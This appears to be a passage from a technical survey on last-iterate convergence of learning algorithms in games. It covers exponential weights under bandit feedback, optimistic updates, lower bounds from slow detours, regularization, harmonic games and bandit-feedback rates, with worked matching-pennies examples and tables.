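Plain exponential weights with a constant rate and bandit feedback can fail even with one player and no randomness in the payoffs. Suppose that one action always pays 1, the other always pays 0.5, and the player starts with even weights and $\eta=0.5$. When the player draws the worse action, its estimated payoff is 0.5 divided by its probability, and the estimate for the better action is zero. Each such draw therefore raises the log-ratio of the worse action's probability to the better action's by at least 0.25. Multiplying the probabilities of drawing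 the worse action in each successive round gives a 7.7% chance that the player uses it forever.

*Small steps no more* describes this as a failure of "aggressive" updates, which commit to one action before trying the others enough.

The same weakness affects the natural policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that coincides with exponential weights here. *Small steps no more* (2025) also proves that a milder relative, the gradient bandit rule, avoids it. This rule multiplies the change in the drawn action's score by one minus that action's probability. If a player keeps drawing the same action, its score therefore changes more and more slowly, and the probability of drawing another action falls no faster than $1/t$. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the player always eventually draws another action. With any constant learning rate, the rule converges to the best action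 with probability one if no two actions have the same average payoff.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had already proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that this rule converges with a constant learning rate, at a speed of order $1/t$. They found that the variance of the updates shrinks whenever progress becomes small, so the learning rate does not need to shrink. Similarly, noise near a strict equilibrium fades when players see what all their actions would have earned.

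In a game, plain exponential weights with bandit feedback can lock into profiles that aren't equilibria. If we add 1 to every payoff of the coordination game, a match gives 2 and a mismatch gives 1. This changes nothing with sampled-action feedback. With bandit feedback, a player who gets 1 for playing A becomes more likely to play A, even if B would have given 2. At $\eta=0.25$, the calculation for each player is the same as in the one-player example, so players who start from even mixes have a chance of $0.077^2$, or about 0.6%, of repeating (A, B) forever.

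Subtracting a constant from the payoffs causes the opposite problem. If every payoff is negative, drawing an action lowers its weight. Each repetition makes the action less likely, so no player can repeat the same action forever.

Players who mix in a fixed amount of uniform play keep trying every action, so they don't lock into a bad one. The mixing also bounds the payoff estimates, so near a strict equilibrium the argument about a random walk with drift should still apply to the weights if both $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are small. The strategies played would then settle at a distance of order $\varepsilon$ from the equilibrium. Nobody seems to have proved convergence from arbitrary starting points with this mixing, even in the coordination game.

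The closest result for several players is another theorem of Lotidis and colleagues. Each player tries a point slightly away from their current one, sees only the payoff there, and estimates the slope from it. If the distance shrinks like $t^{-p}$ with $p<1/2$, play that starts near a robust equilibrium still converges to it with a small constant learning rate, with high probability and as fast as if players observed the slopes directly. The estimates grow like $t^p$, so their accumulated noise grows like $t^{p+1/2}$, which is slower than the linear growth of the drift. To use this in a finite game, players would have to observe the average payoff of a whole profile of mixed strategies. Under bandit feedback they see only the payoff of the single action they drew, and D'Andrea and colleagues leave that case open.

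## Which changes to the algorithm make the last iterate converge at a fixed rate?

Plain exponential weights drifts away from the mixed equilibrium of a zero-sum game at every constant learning rate, but a small change to the update reverses the drift. The best-known version of this change works when players react to each other's exact mixed strategies, and the results below assume this kind of feedback unless stated otherwise.

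### Counting the latest payoffs twice

Write $u^t(a)$ for what action $a$ earns against the opponent's mixed strategy in round $t$. The optimistic version of exponential weights uses twice the latest payoff minus the one before:

$$p^{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;p^t(a)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,[\,2u^t(a)-u^{t-1}(a)\,]\big).$$

The first update has no earlier payoffs to use, so the player uses $u^0$ in both places. Every later update subtracts one copy of the previous round's payoffs. After two or more updates, the total therefore counts the latest payoffs twice, those of round 0 not at all, and all others once. The bracket also equals $u^t(a)$ plus its change since the previous round, so the player predicts the next round's payoffs by assuming that they will change by the same amount again.

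The geometry of the space of cumulative payoffs explains why the guess helps. A plain step in this space follows the tangent to the curve of constant divergence at its starting point, so it ends outside that curve. If both players could react to each other's next strategies, each step would instead follow the tangent at its end point. The starting point would then lie outside the curve through the end point, so play would move inwards. For small $\eta$, the guess is accurate enough to have the same effect.

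The table shows the earlier run of matching pennies repeated with the optimistic update, using the same start and $\eta=0.5$. The last column gives the divergence under the plain rule.

| Round | Row: heads | Column: heads | Divergence, optimistic | Divergence, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.0204 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.551 | 0.401 | 0.0252 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.428 | 0.447 | 0.0163 | 0.048 |
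| 6 | 0.458 | 0.547 | 0.0079 | 0.073 |
| 8 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.0033 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.0013 | 0.162 |
| 14 | 0.493 | 0.505 | 0.00015 | 0.325 |

Play still circles the equilibrium, but on a shrinking path. Near the even mix, each plain round multiplies the distance from equilibrium, measured in log-ratios, by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, or about $1+\eta^2/2$. For $\eta\le 1/2$, the optimistic factor is

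$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2}}\;\approx\;1-\frac{\eta^2}{2}.$$

At $\eta=0.1$ the distance halves about every 137 rounds, while under the plain rule it doubles about every 139. The two rates are also about equal in any other two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. A plain round raises the summed divergence by about $\eta^2/2$ times the payoff variance, and the correction lowers it by about $\eta^2$ times that variance, leaving a net fall of about $\eta^2/2$ times the variance.

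The correction must be large enough for the last iterate to converge. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (Hadiji and Sachs, 2026) studies a version that adds only a fraction $m$ of the latest change in payoffs. In matching pennies with a small learning rate, each round multiplies the distance to a nearby equilibrium by about $1+\eta^2(1-2m)/2$, so $m=1/2$ only cancels the outward drift. The paper shows that fully mixed equilibria of zero-sum games are unstable for every $m\le 1/2$.

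The learning rate can also be too large. In matching pennies, the guess overshoots once $\eta$ exceeds $1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$, and play moves away from the even mix again.

### From Popov's theorem to exponential weights

The idea is older than its use in games. According to Orabona, Popov proposed it for gradient descent in 1980 and proved convergence to a single solution for any constant learning rate below $1/(3L)$, where $L$ bounds how fast the payoffs change with the strategies. In Popov's method, each player moves the probabilities directly in the direction of the payoffs and then projects them back onto the set of mixed strategies.

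Popov's proof tracks the squared distance to a solution, plus a small correction. This sum never rises, and it falls by an amount proportional to the squares of the steps, so the steps must shrink to zero. A point where the projected gradient method stops moving is a solution, so every cluster point is a solution. The sum measured from a cluster point can't rise either, so play converges to that point.

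The middle part of this argument fails for exponential weights because its steps also shrink near the boundary, as they do in potential games. In matching pennies, the steps vanish at every corner of the square, but no corner is an equilibrium. Semenov's 2017 extension of Popov's proof requires a regularizer that is differentiable up to the boundary, which excludes entropy.

The first results for optimistic exponential weights assumed a two-player zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium. Under this assumption, Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved in 2018 that the strategies converge if the constant learning rate is small enough. In 2021, Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues showed that the divergence from equilibrium eventually shrinks geometrically, with constants that depend on the game.

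In June 2026 Orabona removed the assumption that the equilibrium is unique. Play converges to a single equilibrium from any interior start if $\eta<1/(3L)$, but the theorem doesn't give a convergence rate. It covers all smooth problems in which one player minimizes a convex function and the other maximizes a concave one over probability distributions. The missing step was a proof that an action whose probability vanishes can't do better at the cluster point than the actions still in use, which Orabona found with the help of ChatGPT 5.5.

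### A game with a long detour

As mentioned earlier, no speed can hold for all games at once. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, proved this with a family of games that have two actions per player. The row player pays the column player the amount shown, for a small $\delta>0$:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
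| B | 0 | 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player plays T with probability $1/(1+\delta)$ and the column player plays L with probability $1/(2+2\delta)$. For $\delta=0.01$, these probabilities are 0.990 and 0.495.

The column player's payoffs cause the problem. In each round, L's payoff can be up to 1 lower than R's when the row player uses B, but at most $\delta$ higher when the row player uses T. The column player can therefore abandon L quickly but return to it only slowly.

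Suppose $\delta=0.01$ and $\eta=0.1$, and both players start with even mixes. The row player uses B often at first, so R does better than L, and the column player's probability of L falls to about 0.07. Against R, T has a lower loss than B, and by about round 130 the row player uses T with probability 0.99.

From then on, L is better than R by at most 0.01 per round. The column player's log-ratio of L to R therefore rises by at most 0.001 per round, and the probability of L takes about 2,500 rounds to return to 0.495. Meanwhile, T has a lower loss than B, and the row player's log-ratio of T to B climbs to nearly 70.

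Around round 2,600, play passes close to the equilibrium. B is now the better action for the row player, but T has built up such a large lead that the row player keeps playing it with probability near 1 for roughly another 2,500 rounds. The column player keeps shifting towards L, and by about round 5,100 the probability of L is 0.92 and the duality gap is about 0.43. The row player's log-ratio then falls far enough to give B noticeable probability, both players change direction, and a slightly smaller cycle begins.

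Halving $\delta$ roughly doubles the length of the detour without making the gap at its end much smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that, for every constant learning rate $\eta$ up to 1/2, the duality gap exceeds a fixed positive number in some round later than a constant times $1/(\eta\delta)$. They extend the result to games with any even number of actions per player by duplicating actions.

The optimistic gradient method avoids the detour because of its projection. Once the row player's probability of T reaches 1, the projection discards any further advantage of T, so the probability starts to fall soon after B becomes the better action. The method's duality gap after $T$ rounds is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt T$ in every game, and the constant depends only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. The method is also slow if a player projects the *accumulated* payoffs in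 every round instead of the latest strategy. T's lead then keeps growing after its probability reaches 1, and the lower bound applies.

Better predictions of the other players' next strategies don't help either, because the lower bound in *Separation of Nonergodic Uniform Convergence Rates for Regularized Learning in Games* also covers the "conceptual prox" method, in which the players react to each other's actual next strategies. In the paper's *Online Appendix*, Cai, Farina and colleagues extend the bound to learning rates that fall over time but have an infinite sum, provided each round's payoffs stay weighted by that round's rate.

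### Why the optimistic rule stalls near the boundary

In their paper on the optimistic rule, Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain where such delays arise in games with a unique interior equilibrium. The divergence falls in every round, but by an amount proportional to the payoff variance, which is tiny when each player either plays one action almost all the time or has actions that all earn almost the same.

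In the example, the summed divergence starts at 0.64. It falls by about 0.017 in the first 130 rounds and by about 0.0004 in the next 5,000. During those 5,000 rounds, the row player almost never uses B, and the payoffs of the column player's two actions differ by 0.01.

They also sharpened the geometric rate of Wei and colleagues. With $\delta$ now standing for the smallest probability in the equilibrium, the earlier bound on the divergence after $T$ rounds was of the form

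$$e^{1/\delta}\cdot\exp\!\big(-e^{-1/\delta}\,T\big),$$

leaving out constants. Lazarsfeld and colleagues removed the first factor and proved that the dependence on $\delta$ that remains can't be improved.

This bound describes the worst stretches of play, and convergence can be much faster close to the equilibrium. In the example with $\delta=0.01$ and $\eta=0.1$, a linear approximation shows the distance to the equilibrium halving about every 55,000 rounds there. That is slow, but 55,000 is far smaller than $e^{100}\approx 10^{43}$.

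The same analysis also improves the bound on the best iterate, the round with the smallest gap so far. For games with two actions per player, Lazarsfeld and colleagues improved it from order $T^{-1/6}$ to about $T^{-1/2}$. The earlier bound combined two estimates: optimistic play reaches a gap of order $\delta$ early on, and the average gap after $T$ rounds is at most of order $T^{-1/4}\delta^{-1/2}$. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $\delta=T^{-1/6}$, which gives the $T^{-1/6}$ bound.

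This fast rate depends on measuring closeness to equilibrium by the duality gap. When play passes the equilibrium around round 2,600 in the example, the gap is about 0.005, because T and B have nearly equal losses, as do L and R. The divergence is still 0.62, because the row player gives B a probability of about $e^{-70}$, while the equilibrium gives it 0.01. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that even the best iterate has no uniform rate when closeness is measured by the divergence or by the total difference between the probabilities. Stopping early can therefore give a strategy that is hard to exploit, but getting close to the equilibrium probabilities may take arbitrarily long.

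### Playing the average

If the averaged strategies converge, a more direct way to make the last iterate converge is for the players to play those averages. Each player then sees payoffs against the opponent's average, but the learning rule needs payoffs against the opponent's latest strategy. In their paper on turning averages into last iterates, Cai and colleagues recover the needed payoffs by subtraction.

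Each player runs a learning rule privately, which produces a hidden strategy in every round, and plays the average of all hidden strategies so far. If $\bar u^t$ is the payoff vector that the player observes in round $t$, counting from 1, the payoff vector against the opponent's hidden strategy is

$$u^t = t\,\bar u^t-(t-1)\,\bar u^{t-1}.$$

In matching pennies, suppose the row player's heads has an expected payoff of −0.04 against the column player's strategy in round 9 and 0 in round 10. Its expected payoff against the column player's hidden strategy in round 10 is then $10\times0-9\times(-0.04)=0.36$, so that hidden strategy must have played heads with probability 0.68. The row player feeds 0.36 into the private rule.

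The recovery relies on payoffs being linear in the other players' strategies, as they are in two-player games and in networks where each player plays a two-player game against every neighbour. It fails in the three-player parity game, where a payoff depends on the product of two opponents' probabilities, because the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages.

With optimistic exponential weights as the private rule, the duality gap in round $T$ is at most of order $(\ln d)/T$ for $d$ actions, in every zero-sum game of this kind. This bound does not depend on $\delta$, so the construction converges faster than the lower bound allows for playing the optimistic rule's own iterates. However, the strategy in use moves by at most about $1/t$ in round $t$, even though the private learning rate is constant. A player who fixed the rate to keep up with a changing game therefore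 loses that advantage.

### Looking further ahead, and pulling back

Optimistic players guess the next payoffs. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a variant from 2022 in which the players instead compute them in a trial step. Both players first take a plain exponential-weights step with a large rate $\xi$, which brings them close to best replies to each other's current strategies. They then go back to their original strategies and update those with a small rate $\eta$, using the payoffs against the opponent's trial strategy.

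The large trial rate matters a great deal. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, one round multiplies the distance by

$$\sqrt{(1-\eta\xi)^2+\eta^2}.$$

If $\eta$ and $\xi$ are both 0.1, the factor is about 0.995, as for the optimistic rule. If $\eta$ stays at 0.1 and $\xi$ is 5, the factor is 0.51, so the distance roughly halves every round. The factor exceeds 1 again when $\xi$ is above about 20.

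The earlier work had proved convergence without giving a rate. Fasoulakis and colleagues show that the duality gap shrinks geometrically until play reaches an approximate equilibrium, whose accuracy depends on $\eta$. If the equilibrium is unique and $\eta$ is small enough, the gap continues to shrink geometrically to zero, at a rate that again depends on the game. In their experiments, the method matched the optimistic gradient method and sometimes beat it.

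Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that the method does not have the no-regret property, so players lose that protection against arbitrary opponents. The method is more suited to computing equilibria together than to playing against unknown opponents. It also needs payoffs against two strategy profiles in every round.

Another common remedy is regularization, which pulls each strategy slightly towards the even mix. In exponential weights this amounts to raising the old probabilities to a power just below 1:

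$$p^{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;p^t(a)^{\,1-\eta\tau}\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,u^t(a)\big).$$

The influence of an old payoff difference now shrinks by a fraction $\eta\tau$ every round. In matching pennies, a pull $\tau$ a little above $\eta/2$ is enough to make play drift toward the equilibrium instead of away from it. In general, play converges geometrically, but to the equilibrium of a slightly different game.

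According to Cai and colleagues' paper on averages, a pull of order $\varepsilon$ gives an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium after about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ rounds. The players have to choose $\varepsilon$ beforehand. If they instead shrink the pull over time to reach the exact equilibrium, the known rate drops to about $T^{-1/4}$.

### Unequal rates and games that are not zero-sum

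Two players need not agree on a learning rate. Hadiji and Sachs find that what matters for the optimistic rule is the product $\eta_x\eta_y$ of the two rates. In a zero-sum game whose largest absolute payoff is $M$, play converges to an equilibrium from every interior start if

$$\eta_x\,\eta_y\,M^2\;\le\;\frac16$$

and the update has only finitely many fixed points. One player of matching pennies could therefore use a rate of 5 if the other uses 0.03.

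In matching pennies with equal rates, the convergence condition attributed to Wei and colleagues is $\eta\le1/16$, Orabona's is $\eta<1/3$, and that of Hadiji and Sachs is $\eta\le0.408$. The threshold for stability near the equilibrium is higher, at 0.577. The run in the table, at $\eta=0.5$, converges although none of the three conditions covers it.

For two-player games, Hadiji and Sachs derive a threshold for the product below which an equilibrium attracts nearby play and above which it doesn't. For some equilibria, no learning rate is small enough to make them attracting. Near the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, for example, the optimistic rule multiplies a shared lean towards A by about $1+\eta/2$ per round. The players there want to move in the same direction, so anticipating each other only makes them leave the equilibrium faster.

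Harmonic games lie at the opposite end, and the optimistic rule works in all those that satisfy a mild regularity condition. A game is harmonic if each action can be given a positive weight so that, in every action profile, the weighted gains and losses from all single-player deviations add up to zero. Equal weights work in matching pennies, because the loser would always gain 2 by switching and the winner would lose 2. Every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic, but harmonic games can also have more than two players, payoffs that don't sum to a constant, and a curved set of equilibria.

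Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, prove that with a small enough constant rate, the divergence from some equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

$$\exp(-\gamma\,\eta^2\,t),$$

where $\gamma>0$ depends on the game. There may be many equilibria, and the starting strategies determine which one play reaches. The plain rule does the opposite. When the players' payoffs are sums of two-player interactions, they show that it moves away from equilibrium geometrically within any region of bounded divergence.

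Any finite game splits into a potential part and a harmonic part. Plain exponential weights with a small rate converges in almost all potential games, and the optimistic rule converges in these harmonic games. Most games have both parts, and neither theorem covers them.

### Sampled actions

With a constant learning rate, the optimistic correction no longer ensures last-iterate convergence when players learn from sampled actions. Suppose that a player's strategy converges to a mix of two actions, and let $d_t$ be the difference between their payoffs against the actions that the opponents drew in round $t$. The log-ratio of the two actions' probabilities changes by $\eta(2d_t-d_{t-1})$, which must go to zero. Since $d_t$ can take only finitely many values, it must eventually equal exactly half of $d_{t-1}$ in every round. Halving a nonzero number forever produces infinitely many values, so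 $d_t$ must eventually be zero.

The two actions therefore earn the same payoff against every draw that keeps recurring, just as under the plain rule. In matching pennies their payoffs always differ, so the optimistic rule can't converge there either. Any method that reaches a mixed equilibrium from sampled play has to dampen the effect of individual draws, for example by shrinking the learning rate or averaging.

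### What players can achieve with bandit feedback

When players see only the payoff of the action they played, progress has been quick, but the methods are increasingly far from plain exponential weights. Except where noted, the results in the table are for two-player zero-sum games in which the players don't communicate. The last column omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Year | Method | Duality gap after T rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
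|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mirror descent on restricted strategy sets | $T^{-1/8}$ with high probability | $10^{16}$ |
| 2023 | The same, other settings | $T^{-1/6}$ in expectation | $10^{12}$ |
| 2025 | Playing the average, with estimated payoffs | $T^{-1/5}$ with high probability | $10^{10}$ |
| 2025 | Explore or exploit, with a shared random number | $T^{-1/4}$, root mean square | $10^{8}$ |
| 2026 | Mirror descent with a log barrier | $T^{-1/4}$ with high probability | $10^{8}$ |

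Yang Cai and colleagues proved the 2023 rates. The 2025 rate of $T^{-1/5}$ comes from Cai and colleagues' construction for playing the average. The subtraction in that construction creates a new problem by multiplying errors in the estimated payoffs by the round number.

The limit of $T^{-1/4}$ mentioned earlier applies to players who don't see each other's actions. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove it for the root-mean-square gap with a pair of games that differ in the sign of a small number $\varepsilon$. Each entry is the probability that the row player loses 1:

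| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| B | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The column player's best strategy is the even mix whatever $\varepsilon$ is, but the row player's best strategy depends on the sign of $\varepsilon$. If the column player plays L with probability $1/2+\Delta$, then T loses with probability $1/2+\Delta/3-2\Delta\varepsilon$ and B loses with probability $1/2-\Delta/3$. The row player can learn about $\varepsilon$ only through the term $2\Delta\varepsilon$, which shrinks to zero as the column player approaches the even mix.

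After $T$ rounds the row player can tell the two games apart only if the sum of $(\Delta\varepsilon)^2$ over the rounds is not small. If the column player has to stay within $\Delta=T^{-1/4}$ of the even mix, this sum is about $\sqrt T\,\varepsilon^2$. The row player then can't detect an $\varepsilon$ smaller than $T^{-1/4}$, and a wrong guess about the sign leaves a gap proportional to $\varepsilon$.

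If only the expected gap matters, the column player can do better by playing the even mix in most rounds and deviating fully in the remaining fraction $q$. This raises the expected gap by about $q$ and makes the sum about $qT\varepsilon^2$. Setting $q=\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$, which is why the limit for the expected gap is weaker.

Fiegel and colleagues based an algorithm on the same trade-off. Both players explore with a standard bandit rule in a shrinking fraction of rounds, and in the other rounds each plays the average of the strategies the rule has produced for them so far. They must explore in the same rounds, so they need a shared random number. The second method avoids averages, but the players must choose its regularization based on when play will end.

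A year later, *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. Its players use regularization that shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, and replace entropy with the log barrier, the negative sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. Estimated payoffs are very large for rarely used actions, and the log barrier limits their effect in every round, whereas entropy limits it only on average. With high probability, the gap is of order $t^{-1/4}$ in all rounds at once. But the learning rate falls like $t^{-3/4}$, so this is not convergence at a fixed learning rate, and the researchers expect the constants their proof would give to be large.

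*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) reaches about the same rate when the players choose points from general convex sets instead of mixed strategies.

Seeing the opponent's actions would remove the obstacle. The row player in the pair of games above could then estimate each entry of the table separately, and so detect $\varepsilon$ even if the column player always mixed evenly. Fiegel and colleagues note that players who try every action often enough could estimate the whole table with an error of order $t^{-1/2}$ and play the equilibrium of the estimated game, whose gap would shrink at the same rate. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) lists two 2026 papers that use this extra information to get faster last-iterate rates.
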